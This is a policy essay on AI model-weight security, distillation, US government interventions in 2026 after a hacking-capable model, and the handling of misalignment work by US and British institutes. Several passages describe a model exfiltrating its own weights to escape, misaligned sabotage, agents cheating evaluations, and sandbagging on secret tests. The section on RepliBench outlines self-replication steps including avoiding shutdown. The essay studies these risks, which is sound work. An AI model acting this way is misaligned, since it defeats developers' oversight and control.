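RAND gave companies and officials a common scale for discussing the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and found real examples of most of them. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should withstand.

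| Level | Should withstand | Example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | A second login check besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
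| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from the security agencies.

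Limiting how fast data can leave a company's servers works because model weights are so large. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives defenders time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with a thief who controls the company's servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to customers. Checking that the answers came from the model greatly reduces how much data the thief can hide in them. The goal is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

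The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each level above, so the upper levels are informed guesses. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

Safety advocates and security officials worked closely on RAND's report, as its acknowledgements show. They name Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, both long concerned with AI catastrophe, and Anne Neuberger and Chris Inglis, who had held senior cybersecurity posts in the Biden White House. Matheny co-wrote the interim version in 2023. Others later took up the report's scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) attempts to turn the top level into detailed requirements, and it lists RAND's report first in its references,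 ahead of American rules for rooms that hold classified material.

### What governments asked for

Governments were asking companies to guard their model weights before RAND finished its report, including in the White House commitments of July 2023. Before the Bletchley summit that autumn, the British government asked leading developers to publish their policies under several headings, and Anthropic published *Security controls including securing model weights* in response. British and American cyber agencies issued voluntary joint guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, and Britain added a voluntary code of practice in January 2025.

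The most ambitious measure was an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It was part of the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. Companies from the United States and close allies could still move their weights to most countries without applying for a licence. Thieves would have ignored the licence requirement, so the control could only have reduced theft indirectly, by keeping companies from storing weights in badly protected data centres abroad.

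| Measure | What it did about weights | Whom it binds in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Promised to guard unreleased weights | Nobody |
| British guidance, 2023 and 2025 | Advised developers on protecting models | Nobody |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Made companies report how they guarded weights | Nobody; revoked January 2025 |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Told intelligence agencies to watch for spying on AI companies | Nobody; replaced June 2026 |
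| Export control on weights, January 2025 | Required licences for some transfers abroad | Nobody; repealed November 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommended helping companies guard against hackers and insiders | Nobody |
| Defence authorization act, December 2025 | Told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys | The Pentagon, and suppliers once contracts include the requirements |
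| White House order, June 2026 | Made protecting intellectual property a national aim | No company |

Congress was interested in AI security but divided its attention among many AI proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Beyond Export Controls* counted more than 30 AI provisions in the House and Senate versions of the 2025 defence bill. The security requirement that emerged works through purchasing, so it doesn't bind companies that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

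The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, declares it national policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not instruct anyone to help companies guard their weights. The closest instruction requires officials to follow rules on cybersecurity and insider risk when handling models that developers voluntarily show the government before release. The order's section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI for hacking, which is a different offence from hacking an AI company.

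California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a binding American rule on protecting weights. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to go further, proposing a federal law that would class the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal also includes security requirements for weights. Congress has not passed it.

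### How well the companies guard their weights

Anthropic has published more than most companies about its defences. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it says it aims to keep its most powerful models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard behind the phrase "most attackers". The standard, roughly SL3, covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover a foreign intelligence service that designs an attack specifically for Anthropic. When Matheny warned senators about stolen models in 2023, the feared thieves certainly included hostile states, so a company can meet this standard and still be open to the attack that worried Washington most.

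According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded in early April that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". Its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its own staff were using far more autonomous AI agents. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights. Two years earlier, RAND had listed cutting the number of people with access among its urgent priorities, most of which it thought companies could carry out in about a year.

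Progress towards SL5 has been slower. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to find out how much they would reduce productivity, but the prototype lacked comparable physical security. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a survey of the field, finds the same reluctance at other companies, where security teams want better protection but try to avoid slowing development.

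Outsiders have little information about how well companies protect their model weights. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and stressed that no company publicly states its level. Consistent with this guess, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that security varies across the industry and may not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers have made no public commitment on security.

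As of December 2025, that report had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but there had been leaks. Copies of Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after Meta gave researchers access, and the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in, which supports RAND's emphasis on insiders.

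The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that the defences work. Most state hacking groups go undetected for years, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered a theft would also have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### When the thief is the model

Guarding weights also helps a little with loss of control. A model trying to escape its developer would have to copy its own weights off the developer's systems, and the obstacles that slow a spy would slow the model too. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a rogue system copying itself out among the disasters that good security could prevent. Anthropic's August account names both ordinary theft and its own models hacking their way out of company systems as risks.

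The argument for protecting weights from theft therefore covers slightly more of the original safety agenda than it first seems to, because the same protections also help prevent a model from escaping. But a misaligned model can still sabotage the research its developer has asked it to do without escaping.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The stated purpose was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Waiting makes sense for security because the new model has no weights to steal until training begins.

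*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. It is also replacing outside software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). This closely resembles one of RAND's SL5 measures, which allows software only from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

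*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying he is willing to extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The article conflates the training delay with a separate pause in releasing new models, which Anthropic imposed because its filters against misuse weren't good enough.

This is the clearest case so far of a company slowing down partly to protect its weights, but it's a small one. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the slowdown would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which probably explains much of the difference between six weeks and three days.

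The reasons for the delay were also mixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a lab that fears this has good reason to guard its weights. But Anthropic had also gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, and its new shareholders would not want the company's main asset copied.

Two of Amodei's proposals could conflict. Amodei wants auditors to test companies' defences with simulated attacks, and wants independent evaluators to work inside companies with "employee-like access". Every additional insider is a risk on RAND's scale. Companies can reduce that risk by letting evaluators use and study a model but not copy it. However, a company that dislikes scrutiny could cite weight security as a reason to exclude outsiders.

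### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. It sends the stronger model a large number of questions, often through many customer accounts, and uses the answers as training examples. The developer never gets the stronger model's weights, but its own model gains some of the same abilities.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The usual defences against theft do almost nothing to stop it, because the company deliberately sends those answers to customers. The company has to spot suspicious customers, limit how much they can ask, or make the answers less useful for training. Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

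Even so, distillation is now labeled a security problem, as theft is. RAND included it among its 38 routes in 2024 because its study covered the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described "covert, industrial-scale campaigns", and Anthropic had filed the post under national security, among other topics. The post does give a safety reason, which is that those who copy a model's abilities this way may not build matching safeguards. But the same risk exists with any capable model whose developer neglects safeguards, however the developer trained it.

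The US government adopted similar language. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that the US government regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because if copying explains the progress, the chip controls look better and Chinese engineers get less credit for their work.

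Anthropic's countermeasures may help to settle this. The company's early evidence suggested that these measures had cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If other American companies achieve the same and distillation really is the main cause, Chinese models should begin to fall further behind during 2027. If Chinese models keep pace, the official was probably wrong. The test is imperfect because Chinese developers can keep using answers they have already collected, and the harvesters may find new methods.

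Using one label for both distillation and weight theft harms safety policy mainly by confusing the two. A government can act against distillation and appear to have dealt with stolen models without making the weights any more secure. Distillation also attracts more commercial lobbying than weight theft, because it helps competitors undercut American companies on price.

### Ratings for weight security

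Companies would have guarded their weights without the national security argument. As RAND notes, they always had a commercial motive, and a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train is worth protecting from criminals and competitors. The argument therefore deserves little credit for protection up to about SL3.

The national security argument deserves more credit for the work on protecting weights from states, a threat that RAND says discussions of commercial companies often leave out. As a rough guess, the chance that at least one leading company would be working seriously on this protection by the end of 2026 was 90 percent with the argument and 65 percent without it. If so, there is about a 28 percent chance that the work needed the argument, which is medium credit. The argument probably deserves more credit than that for the export control on weights, since chip companies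 and trade officials had little reason of their own to want it.

Government policy has low durability because the one federal rule that would have restricted where companies sent their weights never came into use. The companies' own defences have medium durability because new locks and isolated servers tend to stay in place. However, Anthropic reserves the right to change its goals, and no law would stop a company from relaxing its security to train faster.

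Protecting model weights has a low to medium effect on the risk of misuse. Criminals would now find it hard to steal the best American models, but a determined state might well succeed. The benefit also shrinks as open-weight models improve. If the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind and anyone can download most of them, securing an American model keeps a given ability from criminals for perhaps that long. Protecting weights also slightly reduces the risk of loss of control, but it has no effect on misalignment.

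## The US interventions of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model was general-purpose, but it was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

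Anthropic instead gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and several dozen other organisations to find and fix flaws in important software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

Mythos changed the politics because officials no longer had to rely on predictions. In 2023 Amodei had warned senators about what models might do in two or three years. Now a model had completed the UK institute's simulated attack, and some of the largest American companies were fixing real flaws. Anthropic also made the security argument itself. In its announcement, the company mentioned talks with US officials about the model's abilities and cited those abilities as another reason for America and its allies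 to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

### Executive Order 14409

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review of models before release, which he compared to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). This was a large change for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting requirement on its first day.

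According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports Trump's own explanation, that the order might threaten America's lead over China.

On 2 June Trump privately signed a reduced version. The part of the White House order on frontier models works as follows:

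- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency have 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.
- A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
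- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Much of the rest concerns defence. Agencies must strengthen their own computer systems, help community banks and rural hospitals get AI security tools, and set up a clearinghouse through which companies and the government coordinate fixes for software flaws.

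The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The clause on licensing limits only what this part of the order authorises, so the government remained free to use its powers under other laws, including export control.

The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days for its review, and some in the industry wanted 14. Fourteen days is less than a tenth of America's lead over China, 30 days is about a seventh, and 90 days is between a third and a half. Trump's worry about China therefore had some basis, although the real delay would be shorter than these figures suggest. Rasser points out that a 30-day review could run largely in parallel with the tests that companies already do before release.

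Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the dispute over delay but lost overall, because the final order was practically the same document.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts Trump's order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Trump's order is softer in that participation is voluntary, but it gives officials a say in which customers get a participating company's model first. Biden's order only required companies to send the government information.

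### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to publish it or disclose what it contained. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not.

Officials previewed the framework that month to selected companies, and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 groups on the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed the testing centre's focus on security a year earlier, co-led the effort. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, since everyone else has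 to work without knowing the rules.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without congressional oversight.

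The government produced 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 of the most important records, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal.

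The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government is withholding it partly under the exemption for classified national security information, which is odd if the framework was unclassified in August, as reported then. Officials may have classified it later, or the August report may have been wrong.

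Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government pointed to a draft of the executive order dated 24 May as the legal authority for the framework, but it also withheld that draft.

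There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing these partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments.

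### The memorandum on military AI

Three days after the June order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. No company may materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Exceptions can last no more than a year.

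The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but the company and the Pentagon had been in conflict for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its software for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk". CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the government had never applied this label to an American company.

An army can't sensibly depend on software that its supplier may switch off during a war. But under the same clause, if Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that a model in military use was misaligned, the company could not withdraw it and would need official approval before making any significant repair. The memorandum therefore takes one means of control away from developers, although it also orders research into controllable AI.

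### Amodei asks for compulsory tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei argued that Mythos had settled whether frontier models are strategically important. Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws and chip controls. Amodei wrote that it had been cautious because stronger measures had seemed politically impossible and because rules written before the dangers were clear might have missed the most important ones.

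Amodei now wanted the United States to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo independent tests in four areas:

- hacking;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner.

The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could use that power only for those four risks, and the law would have to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

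In 2023 Amodei had ranked tests for loss of control below those for weapons and hacking. This proposal gives loss of control equal standing, which brings it closer to the original safety agenda than anything the government had adopted. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that the proposal went far beyond what Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

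### The export directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, which American and British government testers had tried to break before the launch. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations doing defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

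At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government had controlled exports of AI chips for years, but Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time it applied such controls to an AI model in use.

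The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. An official said that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. Anthropic maintains that it got a 90-minute ultimatum and was never genuinely asked to cooperate, CEPA reports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no specifics and that other public models could also find the flaws shown in Amazon's demonstration. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

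The order may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That suspicion would explain why the order was about nationality, which has little to do with weak safeguards.

The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which is not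 how AI safety researchers use the word.

Anthropic made concessions too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an additional safeguard that also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

The directive made the voluntary review look much less voluntary. The first withheld message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, one day before the partial return of Mythos 5, so officials may have been using the order's selection process to decide who could have an export-controlled model. OpenAI also limited the release of its most advanced model that summer because of White House concerns.

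The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but Rasser, drawing on a Harvard Law Review analysis, points out that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner queries a model on an American server. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Congress must clearly authorise a power this large. The government lifted the directive a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide.

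### Allies and Chinese open models

European governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security observes that the new memorandum forbids any supplier to cut off the United States in the way Washington had just cut off its allies.

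Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the directive also helped Chinese developers. The day after the directive, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls".

These examples show that sellers saw an opportunity, but they are weak evidence about buyers. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the directive can have affected only the timing and advertising of these releases. Chinese open models were already popular because they are cheap. Better evidence would be a change in what foreign governments and companies bought after June, compared with the earlier trend. Still, a ministry choosing a model in July 2026 would plausibly want one that no foreign government could switch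 off.

For safety, this is a poor result. A customer who moves from Fable to an open-weight model also leaves behind Anthropic's monitoring.

### What caused the turn?

The timing of the June order suggests that Mythos's capabilities were the main cause. Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Safety advocates had been making the security argument since 2023, but in Trump's first fourteen months back in office it had produced nothing stronger than voluntary tests at the Commerce Department.

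The order's content also suggests that alarm about Mythos was the main cause. Advocates had warned about biological weapons for three years, but the order's tests cover only hacking. At a guess, an order this narrow is four times as likely if that alarm was the main cause as it would be otherwise.

The national security argument helped determine how officials acted on their alarm. As after the attacks of September 2001, it helped that a proposal was ready. Companies and government testers had been running pre-release tests since 2024, and the order adapted that method, although it gave the parent agency of the civilian testing centre only a consulting role.

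Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the capability itself, because officials first learned of the capability from Anthropic. The company says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the approach in the order. That is good evidence of access, but it comes from an interested party and doesn't show which clauses changed. Other American companies were close to matching Mythos, so if Anthropic had said nothing, officials would probably still have become alarmed some months later.

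Anthropic's critics make the stronger claim that the company brought the directive on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed it on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". But he also condemned the directive as a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. Just Security quotes both.

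According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet, Sacks defended the directive by saying that Anthropic had itself called Mythos a "cyber weapon" in need of regulation. A company that describes its product this way has little basis for objecting when officials take the description seriously.

LeCun's version leaves out that Amazon's report was the immediate cause and that the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use. Anthropic also had not asked for anything like this. Two days before the government acted, Amodei had called for independent tests and protection against arbitrary decisions. The government instead relied on a competitor's private report and published no findings. The fair criticism is that Anthropic spent years persuading officials that models were dangerous before any law existed to limit how they would respond.

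### Did it go as securitisation theory predicts?

The directive had the speed, secrecy and executive control that securitisation theory predicts. The Commerce Department acted about a day after hearing of the problem, gave no detailed reasons, and needed nobody's consent. The June order fits the theory nearly as well, because its tests are classified and the NSA has a central role.

Other facts don't fit the theory well. Officials who thought survival was at stake are unlikely to have made the review voluntary, or to have lifted the ban 18 days later in return for a better filter and promises. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the directive "baffling" because the same government was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. The government cut off Britain and France while approving chips for Alibaba, which makes little sense as a response to a mortal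 threat.

A more modest explanation is that officials only sometimes believed in the danger, and that invoking security gave them powers they could use quickly for mixed reasons. The feud with Anthropic may have been one of those reasons, though Rasser avoids basing the case on it.

Security arguments don't have to lead to emergency powers. Rasser, who works at a national security think tank, proposes a review agency created by statute that would publish its findings and whose decisions could be appealed in court. In an emergency it would have 72 hours to check a claim, and could order anything from a software fix to a temporary ban. If such an agency had existed in June, the government would have had intermediate options, not just doing nothing or switching off two models worldwide.

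### Ratings for the order and the directive

| | Executive Order 14409 | Export directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Medium | Medium |
| Durability | Medium | Low |
| Effect on risk | Low to medium for hacking, low for other dangers | Low, and possibly negative |

At a rough guess, a federal review of frontier models before release had a 70 percent chance of existing by the end of 2026 with the security argument and a 50 percent chance without it. That gives about a 29 percent probability that the order would not have been issued without the argument. The order is still in force and officials are using it, but it is six months old, depends on companies' cooperation, and could be revoked with a signature.

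The order helps by giving defenders a few weeks to repair software before attackers get the same model. Anthropic had already started doing this on its own, so the order deserves only part of the credit. The order would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was no better at hacking than its predecessors.

The directive was unlikely with or without the security argument. If it had a 10 percent chance of happening with the argument and a 6 percent chance without it, then there is a 40 percent chance that the directive, having happened, would not have happened without the argument. The argument gets credit only in this technical sense, since safety advocates hadn't asked for the policy.

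The directive won the government earlier access to Anthropic's models and proved that officials could stop a release. But it also took a useful tool away from defenders for 18 days and gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models with weaker safeguards. It may also have taught AI companies to be less candid, since Anthropic, whose models the government shut down, had warned more openly than its competitors about what its model could do.

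## What happened to government work on misalignment

Critics of the security argument blame it for some bad policy and for leaving misalignment out of governments' understanding of AI danger. They say the omission happened because safety advocates talked to officials about weapons, hackers and China. The American record since 2025 seems to support the second charge, while the British record mostly doesn't.

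The supposed mechanism is that security agencies look for a culprit, and there is no culprit behind a misaligned model. Governments impose export controls on countries and bring prosecutions against defendants, but misalignment arises in training, quite possibly at an American company that meant no harm, and the remedy is mostly research.

According to NIST's website, the US testing centre's remit includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Alignment researchers look for much the same thing, but this part of the remit doesn't cover an American model that hides its aims from its American developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Both descriptions assume an enemy who might steal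 the asset or carry out the attack.

Even so, several security documents have covered misalignment. The reporting duty Biden imposed under a defence statute covered tests for deception and self-replication. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden told the testing centre to check whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own. Trump's replacement for that memorandum calls for military AI that people can monitor and correct, since soldiers have reason to want weapons that obey orders. Security officials can therefore take misalignment seriously, at least when their own systems might be misaligned.

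### What the US government dropped

ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the US institute's original job as advancing AI safety across a range of risks, including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, which was broad enough to include misalignment. A month before that release, the Commerce Department had made Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, the institute's head of AI safety. But the institute's main draft guidance for developers, published that July, was about misuse. When Trump took office, the government had people and plans for working on misalignment but had finished little of that work.

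The first threat was staff cuts. In February 2025 the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, Fortune (2025) reported. The institute was new, so most of its staff were still on probation and easy to dismiss. Axios (2025) couldn't tell whether officials were targeting them for the subject of their work or for their probationary status. The same cuts were expected to hit more than half of the staff running the government's chip manufacturing programme, which suggests the reason was probationary status. The institute avoided the worst of the cuts.

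In early March NIST sent its research partners a revised agreement. According to Biometric Update, it required them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, following Trump's campaign against "ideological bias" in AI. This is the most direct evidence that the government deliberately dropped safety work, and it doesn't look like the decision of security officials. Removing safety and fairness together makes more sense if someone thought both were left-wing ideas than if they wanted to narrow the programme to weapons and foreign enemies.

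Three months later, Lutnick announced the remit that left out misalignment. He also promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk reported. Carvao (2025) read the renaming as a choice of innovation, speed and competitiveness over reducing long-term risks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". It may have judged that praise would protect the centre better than complaint. If so, a real drawback of the security argument was that it gave a group that wants AI safeguards a reason not to mention the omission of misalignment.

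The institute's consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations also went quiet. It returned in 2026 without "safety" in its name, and FedScoop reported that it was unclear what the members had done since 2024. NIST explained the new direction by citing Trump's AI Action Plan and its own strategy for American technology leadership.

A little misalignment work continued under other headings. The Action Plan recommended research on interpretability and control, and the testing centre published a blog post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Cheating is a mild form of misalignment, but a testing body has to care about it anyway because it makes test results unreliable.

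### What Britain kept

Britain's institute stopped working on societal issues such as bias and AI-generated disinformation when it changed its name, Fortune reports, but it kept working on the risk of losing control of AI.

In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. According to the British government, by February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had passed £27 million (about $36 million), and 60 projects in eight countries had won grants. The fund was more than three times the US centre's entire annual allocation, although part of it is private or foreign money.

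The institute also has its own teams for alignment and for control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. In April 2025 its researchers published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself without permission. They divided the job into four parts:

- getting money and computing power;
- copying its own weights out of the developer's systems;
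- setting itself up on other computers;
- staying there without being shut down.

The researchers concluded that no model they tested was a credible threat yet, but that models could do many of the component tasks and were improving fast. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that success rates on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

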